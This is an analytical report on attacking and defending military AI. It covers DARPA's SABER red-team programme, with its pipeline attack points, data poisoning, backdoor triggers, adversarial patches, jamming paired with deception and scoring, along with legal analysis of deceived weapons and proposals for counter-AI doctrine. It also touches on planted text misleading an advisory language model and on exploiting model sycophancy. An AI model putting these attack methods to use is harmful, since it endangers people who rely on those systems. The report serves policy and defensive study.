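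| 3. The feed from sensors to the data store | Someone alters the video on its way back |
| 4. The database | Stored pictures of trucks get the label "bus" |
| 5. The model | Someone changes its weights |
| 6. The live feed to the model in use | Video frames arrive late or damaged |
| 7. Queries to the model | Its answers reveal how it scores trucks |
| 8. The scene during a mission | A truck carries an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger |

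Probing the model (point 7) does no damage by itself but can make a patch (point 8) much more effective. Poisoning a database also pairs naturally with showing the trigger later. Parking trucks beside red sheets requires no hacking, but it works only if the enemy films them, keeps the footage and trains its model on it.

Bastian complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". DARPA's example of poisoning shows why the rest of the pipeline matters. An attacker who tampers with retraining data might make a weapon's model fail in one chosen kind of landscape while it still performs well on test ranges. The owner's tests would then not reveal the problem.

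### A ground vehicle and a drone

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises. In both, the red team attacks during four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. It uses only existing methods in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' new tools in the others. The contractors do not have to improve the defences of the systems they attack, but the red team will share what it learns with those systems' developers.

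In the first exercise, an unmanned vehicle has to cross rough country to a destination, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. One bidder assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, an off-road driving programme that DARPA has since completed, and DARPA's answer did not contradict this. RACER's software slows the vehicle when it meets something unusual, such as an awkwardly parked vehicle or warning cones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. An attacker might therefore be able to slow such a vehicle by keeping its software uncertain, without making it mistake a rock for a road.

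The vehicle has many sensors, probably including cameras, thermal imaging, radar, satellite navigation and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. DARPA told bidders to consider effects on more than one of them. But a ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, so the red team has a good idea of where to put an object for its sensors to detect. A drone may have only an ordinary camera and a thermal one, but it can approach from any direction.

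The drone exercise is based on a problem that Ukraine's drone makers faced, in which electronic warfare cut drones off from their operators. The developers want the aircraft to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission even after this happens. The red team can jam or hijack the control link and then try to mislead the software by manipulating its sensor data.

Jamming and deception are more effective together. Suppose a pattern fools the drone's software on half of its approaches, and an operator with a working video link corrects 80% of those mistakes. The deception then succeeds on 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of approaches. If a jammer cuts the link, the operator can't correct any mistakes, and the figure rises to 50%. So a jammer that no longer stops the drone could still make a painted pattern five times as effective. This effect is the best argument in the SABER documents for planning electronic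 warfare and counter-AI together.

### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures the red team with a single score, which the slides call *R*:

R = 1 ÷ (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

*P* is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so 1 means the attack had no effect and 0 means the system failed completely. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled so that neither exceeds 1. The three weights, θ, add up to 1 and reflect what matters most in the exercise. A better attack has a lower *P*, *T* or *C* and so a higher *R*.

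Take weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The red team slows a vehicle from 5 metres a second to 2, so *P* is 0.4, with *T* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.5:

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 2.11

If the team then halves the time to 0.3, *R* rises to 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.50, a gain of 19%. DARPA expects gains over the baseline to reach 10% by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine. The team would almost reach the month-six target without slowing the vehicle any further. To get the same gain from speed alone, it would have to slow the vehicle to 1.25 metres a second.

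Rewarding quick and cheap attacks makes military sense, because one that takes months to prepare may come too late for the battle. But with the same weights, an attack that costs nothing, takes no time and has no effect scores 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, nearly as much as the one that cut the vehicle's speed by 60%. An attack that stops the vehicle completely at the maximum time and cost also scores 2. A rise in *R* may therefore mean only that the red team's attacks have become quicker or cheaper.

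DARPA says the score should show a range of trade-offs rather than one winner, which is a reasonable use if the agency also reports *P*, *T* and *C* separately. It has not published the weights, which may change between the exercises. If they do, the scores for the vehicle and the drone would not be comparable.

Bastian's slides also define the drone measure inconsistently. They describe *P* as performance under attack divided by performance without attack, but the accompanying table divides the mission *failure* rate under attack by the success rate without attack. If a drone completes 90% of its missions normally and 30% under attack, *P* should be 30 ÷ 90 = 0.33, but the table's formula gives 70 ÷ 90 = 0.78. If the red team made every mission fail, the table's formula would give 1.11 and lower the team's score for a perfect result. The table is probably a mistake, because the call for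 proposals, published on the same day, defines *P* consistently.

### What the attacker has to know

SABER compares four levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights. Grey-box access usually means partial knowledge, such as the type of model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. DARPA does not define the fourth level, "hidden-box", but it used the term when answering a bidder's question about "no box", which suggests no access at all.

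A copy of the model can help an attacker a great deal, as Zhu and colleagues found when they tested their thermal clothing on detectors they had not designed it against. Under the call for proposals, SABER's red team gets no passwords, weights or pre-installed backdoors before an attack. DARPA later told bidders that it would also vary how much the team knew, including some white-box access, presumably to find out how much each level of knowledge helps.

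A real enemy can move up these levels in several ways. It can break into a network, recruit an insider, or take the computer from a drone it has shot down. It can also guess which public model the developers started from and practise on it.

In TrojAI research, Reese and colleagues also found that models develop "natural trojans" without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An enemy with little access who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it like a planted backdoor. Two armies that train on similar pictures might share some shortcuts, which would let an attacker look for them in its own models first. Nobody has shown this with military systems.

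### How the attacker can tell whether it worked

A researcher can run the same test with and without the attack and compare the results. *SABER* (2026), an unrelated paper that shares the programme's name, trained an AI agent to reword a robot's instructions so that the robot would fail. After each attempt, the agent's reward was based on comparing the attacked run with a normal run of the same task. In war, an attacker usually can't make this comparison because it sees only the run that it attacked.

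DARPA's red team can learn from the results of the experiments, but DARPA ruled out any back-and-forth with the team that runs the vehicle or drone. The agency plans to test poisoned data but has not guaranteed that the developers will train on everything the red team plants, and a real attacker would have no such guarantee either.

An attack on a moving vehicle has a more visible result, but an ambiguous one. Suppose a vehicle stops at 20% of unusual objects anyway and at 60% of those that carry an effective pattern. An attacker who thinks the pattern has an even chance of being effective, and then sees the vehicle stop once, can raise that estimate to

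0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

Three stops in three independent attempts would raise it to 96%. But the attacker has to know the normal stop rate of 20% to calculate this, and an enemy whose vehicles keep stopping beside the same odd panels will probably investigate. DARPA also plans to experiment with how stealthy the attacks are.

Even DARPA, with access to both sides, may struggle to measure small improvements. A drone mission either succeeds or fails, so each one provides little information. A test of 20 missions would have as wide a margin of error as the Nemesis brigade's 20 flights in Ukraine, and a 10% gain in *R* could be too small to detect. Average speed is a better measure in this respect because every run of the ground vehicle produces a number rather than a pass or fail.

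### No public results yet

No results from the SABER exercises were public by early December 2026. DARPA originally planned to start in November 2025 but gave bidders four more weeks, as Military Aerospace's *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025) reported. At least some of the contracts came later than planned. BAE Systems received one worth $3,888,370, dated 1 February 2026 in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). It covers physical attacks, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

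The programme is due to last 24 months, with the vehicle exercise in months 5 to 13 and the drone exercise in months 14 to 22. If the programme began with BAE's contract, the vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise would end in November 2027. If DARPA kept to its original start date, the vehicle exercise finished in November 2026.

Much of what the red team learns may stay secret. Participants in the exercises need at least a SECRET clearance, and contractors must get DARPA's approval before publishing anything.

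## Legal responsibility when a deceived weapon kills civilians

DARPA's red team tries to slow a vehicle or disrupt a drone's mission. Deceiving an armed machine in a war could also make it fire at civilians, and lawyers disagree about when responsibility passes from the weapon's owner to the side that deceived it.

Jonathan Kwik describes a hypothetical case in his Lieber Institute article. Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday the guns shoot dozens of people coming home from the market, all holding turtle figurines that a vendor gave away that morning. The outcry forces Alpha to withdraw all its guns. Weeks later, Alpha's investigators conclude that its opponent, Beta, 3D-printed the figurines, smuggled them into town and deliberately distributed them. Like the real turtle from the Massachusetts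 Institute of Technology, the figurines carried a pattern that the software classified as a rifle.

Beta never touched Alpha's guns, and it needed only a printer and a capable technical team to deceive them. Alpha can argue that Beta chose the victims, while Beta can argue that Alpha's guns fired the shots. Kwik worries that if each side can plausibly deny having been in control, neither will take the precautions the law requires of an attacker.

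### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but the United States and Israel have not. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a force can carry out an attack even when it is only defending itself. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, explains which duties depend on whether a countermeasure counts as an attack.

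| Article | Rule | Does it bind a side whose countermeasure is not an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | No killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy; ruses are allowed | Yes |
| 38 | No misuse of the red cross and similar emblems | Yes |
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from military targets | Yes |
| 51(2), (4), (5) | No attacks on civilians, no indiscriminate attacks, no attacks that cause excessive civilian harm | No |
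| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians | Yes |
| 57(2) | Before an attack, check the target, reduce the risk to civilians, and refrain if the harm would be excessive | No |
| 58 | Protect civilians under one's own control from the dangers of military operations | Yes |

Deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" means comparing it with the military advantage that the attacker expects. A side whose countermeasure is not an attack does not have to make this comparison. However, Kwik thinks that side is still prohibited from using the countermeasure if the enemy's weapon will obviously attack people indiscriminately in a crowded street.

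### Between jamming and hijacking

Jamming is normally lawful because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and false information. If jamming makes a bomb miss its target and hit a house, the side that dropped the bomb is still the attacker. An attacker must expect countermeasures and limit the danger they might create for civilians.

A hacker who takes over an armed drone and shoots civilians with it becomes the attacker. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, says that anyone who "wrests control" of a weapon is responsible for its use. The hacker's responsibility depends on how much control they have and how long they keep it.

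Fooling a model gives an attacker more control over a weapon than jamming it, but less than hijacking it. Beta decided what the guns would mistake for a rifle and who would carry it, but Alpha decided where to put the guns and when to switch them on. A plastic turtle is also not violent in itself, so it is less clear that using one counts as an attack. Lawyers had already faced this problem with malicious software, and many now treat a cyber operation as an attack if its author could foresee that it would cause death, injury or physical damage.

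The *Oslo Manual* also covers interference short of a takeover, and holds the interfering side responsible if it chooses the target or intends the weapon to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If that side only foresees indiscriminate fire, the weapon's owner apparently remains the attacker. Kwik would hold the interfering side responsible in this case too, because even a careful owner often cannot detect an adversarial pattern before the weapon reacts to it.

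### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik's test depends mainly on what the deceiver knows and intends. He distinguishes five strategies. In a false positive, the software mistakes something else for an enemy target, and in a false negative it misses a real target.

| Strategy | Aim | Harm to the weapon's owner | Harm to civilians | Is the countermeasure an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Make the weapon fire on its own side | Intended | Certain, likely or not expected | Yes |
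| Civilian false positive | Make it fire on civilians | Certain, likely or not expected | Intended | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Make it waste fire on anything else | Certain, likely or not expected | Certain, likely or not expected | If harm to either is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | Make it overlook real targets | Not expected | Not expected | Usually not |
| Random drop | Make it less accurate in any way | Likely or not expected | Likely or not expected | If harm to either is reasonably foreseeable |

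"Certain" here means the deceiver knows the harm will almost surely happen. "Likely" means the deceiver thinks the harm is highly probable and goes ahead anyway, which lawyers call recklessness.

The turtles cause a civilian false positive, meaning that Alpha's guns mistake civilians for targets. Beta handed them out because it wanted the guns to shoot villagers and the deaths to discredit Alpha. Handing them out was therefore an attack by Beta, carried out through Alpha's guns. It violated the ban on attacking civilians in Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I, and those responsible might be guilty of a war crime under Article 85.

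If Beta had only wanted the guns to use up ammunition and had not cared what they hit, the error would have been an agnostic false positive. Giving the turtles to villagers would still have been an attack because Beta could foresee the deaths, whereas putting the same pattern on barrels in an empty field would not have been an attack. If Beta had made the guns fire on Alpha's own patrols, the error would have been a military false positive, and the soldiers would have been lawful targets. Beta would still have had to consider the villagers near them, for instance by triggering the error only when few people were in the street.

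Beta's guilt does not release Alpha from its own duties towards the villagers. Alpha had to monitor its guns, intervene if they became dangerous and make them resistant to countermeasures. Kwik limits the last duty to countermeasures that an owner can foresee and identify. Alpha could hardly have noticed the pattern on the figurines, but researchers had published the original turtle years earlier, so Alpha should have known that such patterns were possible. An officer watching the guns might also have switched them off after the first shots.

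A patch that hides soldiers from an autonomous tank causes a false negative. It makes the tank less violent, and Kwik compares it to camouflage. Some lawyers define hostilities more broadly, to include acts that damage the enemy's military capacity without hurting anyone, and on that view a very effective patch could be an attack. The classification would make little practical difference, because the patch adds hardly any risk to civilians. It could add some indirectly if the tank's owner responded by lowering the detection threshold, but that would be the owner's choice.

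Random drops in accuracy are the hardest to classify. The deceiver wants errors of any kind, often so that the owner loses confidence in the weapon and withdraws it. Suppose 500 people a day walk past a sentry gun in a town, and it mistakes one in 100,000 for an enemy. It will wrongly fire at someone about once every 200 days. If interference raises the error rate to one in 1,000, it will do so about every two days, and the deceiver could easily foresee this. On a desert road that no civilians use, the same interference would probably not count as an attack on this basis.

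Kwik considers data poisoning less likely to count as an attack, because whoever plants the data rarely knows when, where or how the enemy will use the model. A backdoor is the most likely to count, since its author largely controls when the error occurs. The test may be unworkable for false messages inserted into a drone swarm, because the behaviour of a decentralised swarm emerges from many small interactions and may be impossible for either side to predict.

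### Smoke, jamming and Boothby's response

A test based on foreseeable harm could turn some ordinary countermeasures into attacks. Kwik classes smoke that blinds guided bombs as a random drop. A defender who lays smoke around a bridge in a town can foresee that a bomb may hit nearby houses, yet Kwik also writes that a smokescreen is not in itself an attack. The jamming over Kyiv raises the same problem, since few people would call Ukraine the attacker if a Russian drone lost its satellite navigation and hit a home. In the Second World War, the British sent Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb British civilian neighbourhoods. Kwik cites this as an agnostic false positive, so if his test applied to ordinary deception, Britain might count as an attacker in those bombings.

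Kwik would presumably answer that people know about smoke and jamming and can hold their fire, whereas an imperceptible pattern gives a weapon's owner no such chance. This is a good reason for a special rule on hidden patterns, but it does not separate AI countermeasures from electronic warfare very clearly. A spoofed satellite signal is also invisible, and some AI countermeasures, such as the white stripes on Russian trucks, are easy to see.

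William Boothby, a retired deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, puts more weight on what the interfering side wants. In earlier work, he argued that a defender who "parries" violence, redirecting it away from its target without choosing a new one, does not become an attacker. He takes a similar position in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), a response to Kwik's newly funded research project on countermeasures against military AI. Boothby sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an incoming missile and uses it to cause harm, but if it only deflects the missile, the state that fired it would probably remain the attacker. He leaves open the cases in between, including most deceptions of AI, and hopes Kwik's project will help clarify them.

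Boothby also raises questions that Kwik's five strategies do not cover. A deflected missile might land in a third country, and lawyers would have to decide which state had used force against that country under the UN Charter. In a criminal trial, the perpetrator could be the person who fired the weapon or the person who interfered with it. The perpetrator would be even harder to identify if one AI system chose the target and another diverted the weapon towards civilians.

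When a language model advises a commander, a human decision comes between the deception and the harm. If planted text leads the model to recommend the wrong target, an officer still has to approve the strike. In the Lieber Institute article, Kwik suggests asking whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the advice, and whether the deceiver could have foreseen that the officer would follow it.

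### Deceiving a machine with a Red Cross label

Suppose Beta gives its soldiers sunglasses that cause an autonomous tank's software to label the wearers as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The tank holds its fire while they approach. This resembles perfidy, which means leading an enemy to believe that the law requires them to protect someone, intending to betray that confidence. Watts warns in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that even one act of perfidy can permanently end humanitarian dealings between enemies.

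Article 37 bans perfidy only when it leads to death, injury or capture. If the soldiers merely destroy an empty tank, they have probably not violated it. If they go on to kill Alpha's troops, it is unclear whether they deceived anyone in the legal sense, since a classifier computes scores and has no beliefs. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, although he thought the case for perfidy was stronger if the trick made a human operator cancel a strike. Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) described perfidy as requiring "a mental state capable of consciousness and intentionality".

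By June 2026 both had joined Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, in arguing for a broader interpretation. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmit humanitarian identification codes. An enemy AI system classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. The three argue that this is already perfidy, because the signal led the enemy to grant the convoy legal protection, which the sender then exploited. In their view, it should not matter whether a person or a machine processed the signal.

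Their best argument, which they call a "compliance paradox", is that if the law allowed this trick, an army that built its weapons to respect medical signals would be easier to attack than one that ignored them. Armies would have a reason to make their weapons less responsive to such signals, which would endanger real ambulances. The broader interpretation therefore fits the purpose of Article 37 better, but the word "believe" still favours the narrower one. A criminal court might hesitate to convict anyone on the broader interpretation, since courts generally read criminal offences narrowly.

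Intent would also be hard to prove in the sunglasses case. Beta cannot see the tank's output, so its engineers may know that the tank does not shoot without knowing that the software reports ICRC staff. White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their argument to deliberate deception by the people who design or direct a system.

Misusing the red cross emblem is a separate violation under Article 38, even if nobody is harmed or deceived. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in the defence industry, conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that it makes no difference whether the false emblem misleads a human or a machine. But Article 38 probably does not cover the sunglasses, because they don't show the emblem and only produce the label that it might produce. Lawyers also disagree about whether digital identifiers such as internet addresses count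 as protected signs.

The ICRC is testing a digital emblem with a certificate that makes it hard to forge. The certificate could help a weapon check a signal from a medical convoy, but it would not help software that recognises medical staff only by their appearance.

A related trick would make surveillance software report dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a military building, so that the enemy cancels a strike. Kwik is inclined not to call this human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that people live in the empty rooms beside an arms depot.

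### Legal review of new countermeasures

Article 36 obliges states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies in peacetime and begins when a state studies the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) defines a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability, and a method is the general way a force uses weapons or equipment.

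If these definitions apply to counter-AI, whether a trick is an attack also affects whether lawyers review it. Beta's turtles would be a weapon, but a patch that only hides soldiers would not. It is debatable whether the patch would count as a means or method of warfare. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review the patch.

Buchan argues that an existing weapon needs a new review after a material change. Adjusting a hiding pattern to a retrained enemy model probably would not count as one, because the pattern's purpose stays the same. Using the technique to draw fire onto other objects would be a much bigger change.

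The owner of the deceived weapon has to review it too. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software classifies it as a military vehicle. If technical experts can't satisfy the reviewers that a weapon is secure, the reviewers may limit it to defensive use or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. Human control might have saved the villagers in Kwik's story. But reviewers acting in good faith could still approve a poisoned model.

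Velenczei has proposed an additional "perfidy review" for AI weapons that might learn by trial and error to fake a surrender or misuse medical symbols. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026), reviewers would examine which signals the weapon can send and what behaviour its training rewards. A red team would then test the weapon, and a human would have to oversee any interaction that involves protected signs.

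Few governments seem to carry out even the ordinary reviews. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Those countries usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any has reviewed a counter-AI technique.

### The manual on AI in warfare

States broadly agree that existing international law governs military AI throughout its life cycle, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series*. In January 2025, a group of lawyers led by Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts began drafting the institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, formerly known as the West Point Manual, to try to set out what that means in practice. Kwik is a member of the drafting team.

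The drafters intend the manual to record a range of reasonable legal views, so it may well present both Kwik's test and Boothby's narrower approach. It will not create new law. The drafters started with lethal autonomous weapons but have since added decision-support systems, and they list AI's vulnerabilities among their four main technical and legal challenges.

At a workshop for the manual in Singapore in April 2026, White discussed data poisoning in peacetime, which the rules on attack do not clearly cover. He found that the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force offer only partial guidance. Zhixiong Huang, another speaker, called for a new treaty on military AI but acknowledged that divisions among the major military powers would make one hard to agree on.

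The Lieber Institute expects work on the manual to continue into 2027, and the NUS Centre for International Law lists 2028 as the publication year. Some armies already paint their trucks to confuse drones, and they will have to rely on their own lawyers until the manual is published.

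## Proposals for an American or allied counter-AI doctrine

The United States, Britain and NATO do not seem to have published a doctrine for attacking an enemy's AI. Such a doctrine would cover who should prepare a countermeasure, when to use it and how to find out whether it worked. Individual writers and advisory bodies have proposed parts of one, and they disagree mainly about how to divide effort between attacking enemy AI and protecting their own side's.

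### Chuck de Caro's four avenues

De Caro's plan is the most openly offensive. In a C4ISRNET article and a longer version for Blaze Media, he recommends polluting language models, using Conway's law to find flaws, exploiting the biases of enemy leaders, and attacking chips with radio-frequency weapons.

He proposes polluting language models by giving secret weapons names that already mean something else. He suggests calling a new American fighter "Stormy Daniels", after the pornographic film actress, so that Chinese soldiers who searched for it would waste time on irrelevant pictures. This might work against a search for the name alone, but analysts and language models also use context. Suppose 10 million web pages mention the name and 1,000 of them are about the aircraft. If the word "radar" appears on half of the aircraft pages and on 0.01% of the others, adding it to the search leaves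 about 1,500 pages, 500 of them about the aircraft. That raises the share of relevant results from one in 10,000 to one in three.

De Caro's own examples suggest that odd names do not hide much. He points out that a search for "Flying Prostitute" brings up the B-26, an American Second World War bomber, and that "Tonopah" and "Goatsucker" together bring up the F-117 stealth fighter.

He also proposes paying a media agency to run promotions full of common words such as "tire" and "bicycle", which he thinks would "clog" a language model. But a model has a fixed number of weights and does not fill up, and its training data already includes a great deal of text containing such words. The poisoning experiments suggest using a few carefully built examples with a rare trigger rather than a large volume of text.

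In the 1960s, the American computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. De Caro adds a corollary, that a more dogmatic design team is easier to sabotage. As evidence, he cites Google's Gemini, whose image generator drew Black Nazi soldiers and female Asian popes in February 2024. Google said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where this made no sense.

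The fault in Gemini's image generator was a design failure that no outsider caused. Users noticed it quickly, and Google stopped the generator from drawing people. A saboteur needs a fault that stays hidden until it is useful, and the Gemini case does not show how to create or find one.

De Caro suggests putting an expert on PLA culture in charge of a team that would imitate how the PLA communicates and look for the resulting weaknesses. This seems unlikely to reveal much about a model's weights, which depend more on the training data than on how the PLA is organised, but it makes more sense for the rest of the AI pipeline. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, an article in an American military journal, point out that armed forces usually have separate units for building the computing infrastructure, making the models and using them, and that these units are likely to work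 in isolation. If the people who label pictures never hear from the people who fly the drones, a false label may go uncorrected for a long time. An attacker could look for such gaps, which American forces also have, but would need good information about how particular Chinese units work together.

On leaders' biases, de Caro argues that Hitler's hatred of "Jewish physics" ruined the German atomic programme, and that Xi Jinping's wish for a world-class military by 2027 could be a similar weakness. The Allies did not cause the German failure by exploiting Hitler's prejudice, so this example, too, shows a mistake rather than a countermeasure. De Caro also equates Xi's term "informatization" with AI, but Chinese military writers generally use it for computers and networks and call the AI stage "intelligentization".

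Haste might still lead Chinese developers to skip tests, but an attacker would have to find out which ones. The sycophancy that Chinese military writers warn about in AI models offers a more practical way to exploit a leader's bias.

Of the four avenues, radio-frequency weapons have the clearest mechanism and by far the best evidence, although the public tests do not support de Caro's three-mile range. They also have the least need for a new doctrine, because American electronic warfare doctrine already covers them.

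### AI developers as targets

De Caro goes further, writing that when a technology creates an existential threat, its individual developers become "strategic targets". He cites the British raid on the German rocket scientists at Peenemünde in 1943, and the American agent Moe Berg, whose orders in 1944 were to kill the physicist Werner Heisenberg if he seemed close to building an atomic bomb. He also mentions five Iranian nuclear scientists, whom Israel allegedly assassinated. He says advances in AI "may be dealt with in similar fashion", and the Blaze Media version adds that "bullets are cheap".

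The main objection is legal. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts the basic rule. A civilian who trains models in a company laboratory is normally too far removed from the fighting to lose this protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross took that view of weapons research in its 2009 guidance, although some experts it consulted doubted whether it would hold in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear scientists in the Second World War.

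It is not always clear who may lawfully be attacked for working on military AI. PLA officers who do research are members of the armed forces, so an enemy may lawfully attack them in an armed conflict. A civilian engineer who adjusts a drone's model for a particular strike may be taking a direct part in hostilities while doing so. Outside an armed conflict, the law of war does not permit killing either of them, and a long-standing executive order forbids American government employees to take part in assassination.

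Killing developers would also be a poor way to stop an existing AI system, since the weights stay on the drones. Even de Caro credits the Peenemünde raid with only "marginal success", and it killed far more foreign labourers than scientists. He also thinks Berg was right to let Heisenberg live. The United States would set a dangerous precedent for itself, because much of the AI its forces use comes from civilians at private companies.

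### Australia's data deserts

An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence department website, proposes that Australia, which cannot match China's investment, adopt "hybrid counter-AI", a combination of strong defences and selected attacks. By the essay's account, Israel and Singapore already take this approach. Britain and the United States concentrate on resilience, which risks leaving them always a step behind. China and Russia prefer to strike first by poisoning data, stealing models or sabotaging algorithms, which risks escalation.

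The essay overstates how far Australia is behind the United States. It says the United States spent about $875 billion on AI in 2022, but its own table gives $767 billion for the whole American defence budget and $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion a year for military AI research. Australia's technology fund of $0.5 billion over ten years comes to $0.05 billion a year. Ignoring any difference in currency, the American figure is roughly 16 to 50 times Australia's, which is still far too wide a gap to close soon.

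Because a full hybrid strategy would take years, the essay proposes two stopgaps. "Data Deserts" would deprive the enemy's AI of data by jamming its sensors, keeping radios silent and removing Australian doctrine and other military information from the internet. "Inverse Logic" would confuse the AI with things it was not trained to recognize, such as drones that move like flocks of birds, false fleet movements and decoys that fit no category.

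A data desert mostly requires ordinary secrecy and electronic warfare, so Australian forces could start quickly. But deleting a document now does not remove it from an enemy's archive or from a model that has already trained on it. If every sensor fails in one patch of sea, the enemy may also learn where to look. Australian officers also need to read their own doctrine, which limits how secret it can be.

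Inverse Logic rests on the doubtful claim that strange inputs would cause "analysis paralysis" by using up the enemy's computing power. Like the electromagnetic noise in the Chinese concept, they might slow down a command system but would hardly add to an image model's workload. An image model would more likely make an unpredictable error. Inverse Logic acknowledges that an enemy's AI might respond aggressively to erratic inputs and speed up a conflict, and that data deserts could damage trust with allies. It recommends red lines and a review after each use.

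### NATO's thresholds

Kunertova's Atlantic Council study, funded by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, is mainly about what an enemy might do to NATO's AI. The experts she consulted thought the most likely actions were blinding reconnaissance sensors, confusing algorithms with misinformation, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories.

A workshop in Washington also discussed how NATO should respond to a fast, AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region. Participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, often in parallel, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They considered nuclear electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which are designed to damage electronics, unacceptable over NATO territory. They thought escalation depends much more on the choice of target, the damage and the casualties than on whether a weapon uses AI.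 This is expert opinion about a hypothetical case, but it suggests that a counter-AI doctrine should base its limits on a weapon's effects rather than its technology.

Kunertova recommends that NATO agree in advance on what would trigger a response and give commanders authority before a crisis. She also asks whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation, but doesn't answer. This matters because NATO depends on its members for certain cyber operations. If poisoning counts, a NATO commander may have to wait for a member government's approval. If it doesn't, a unit that posts misleading pictures for an enemy to collect might not need that approval, even though the effect could be the same as if it had broken into the enemy's database.

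### Hardening American AI

Tye Graham and P. W. Singer draw a more defensive conclusion from the Chinese concept they describe in Defense One. They want the United States to test its AI continually against red teams rather than rely on one-off demonstrations. Developers should record where training data came from, so that they can remove a corrupted batch, and monitor models in the field for unusual behaviour. Units should also have a safe fallback for when a model fails. For example, a drone that detects possible deception might return to base or refer the decision to an operator instead of choosing a target.

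They also want opposing forces in American exercises to have AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment, and every major exercise to include real and fake targets. This may be the most useful measure for both attack and defence. The unit playing the enemy would learn to fool American AI, and some of that skill should carry over to foreign systems. None of the hardening measures would directly disable an enemy's AI, though.

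### What governments have published

In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, called for preparations to counter adversaries' autonomous systems. In *Counter Autonomy* (2020), the board reported that its members had "struggled to find" American programmes to counter such systems, apart from the many for shooting down drones.

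The board defines counter-autonomy as anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission. This includes physically destroying it, confusing its sensors, poisoning its data, launching cyber attacks and making operators lose trust in the system, as well as protecting against these methods. Counter-autonomy is broader than counter-AI because an autonomous system may contain no trained model.

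The Defense Science Board recommended putting one senior official in charge of counter-autonomy. This official would have the same authority as the head of autonomy work but be separate from that person, to ensure independent thinking. The board also wanted the armed services to create red teams, tactics for using countermeasures, and an opposing force that imitates enemy autonomy. The public summary withholds the recommendation on intelligence as sensitive, and a list of the board's reports offers the full report only on request. The board's findings are advice and do not represent Pentagon policy.

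The main official American text on military AI is now the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It directs the intelligence agencies to prioritise studying foreign AI, from chips and data to models and their uses. It also requires that no adversary or company be able to disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. Those three actions are close to a definition of counter-AI, but the memorandum's public text covers only defending against them, not using them on an enemy. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may cover offensive use.

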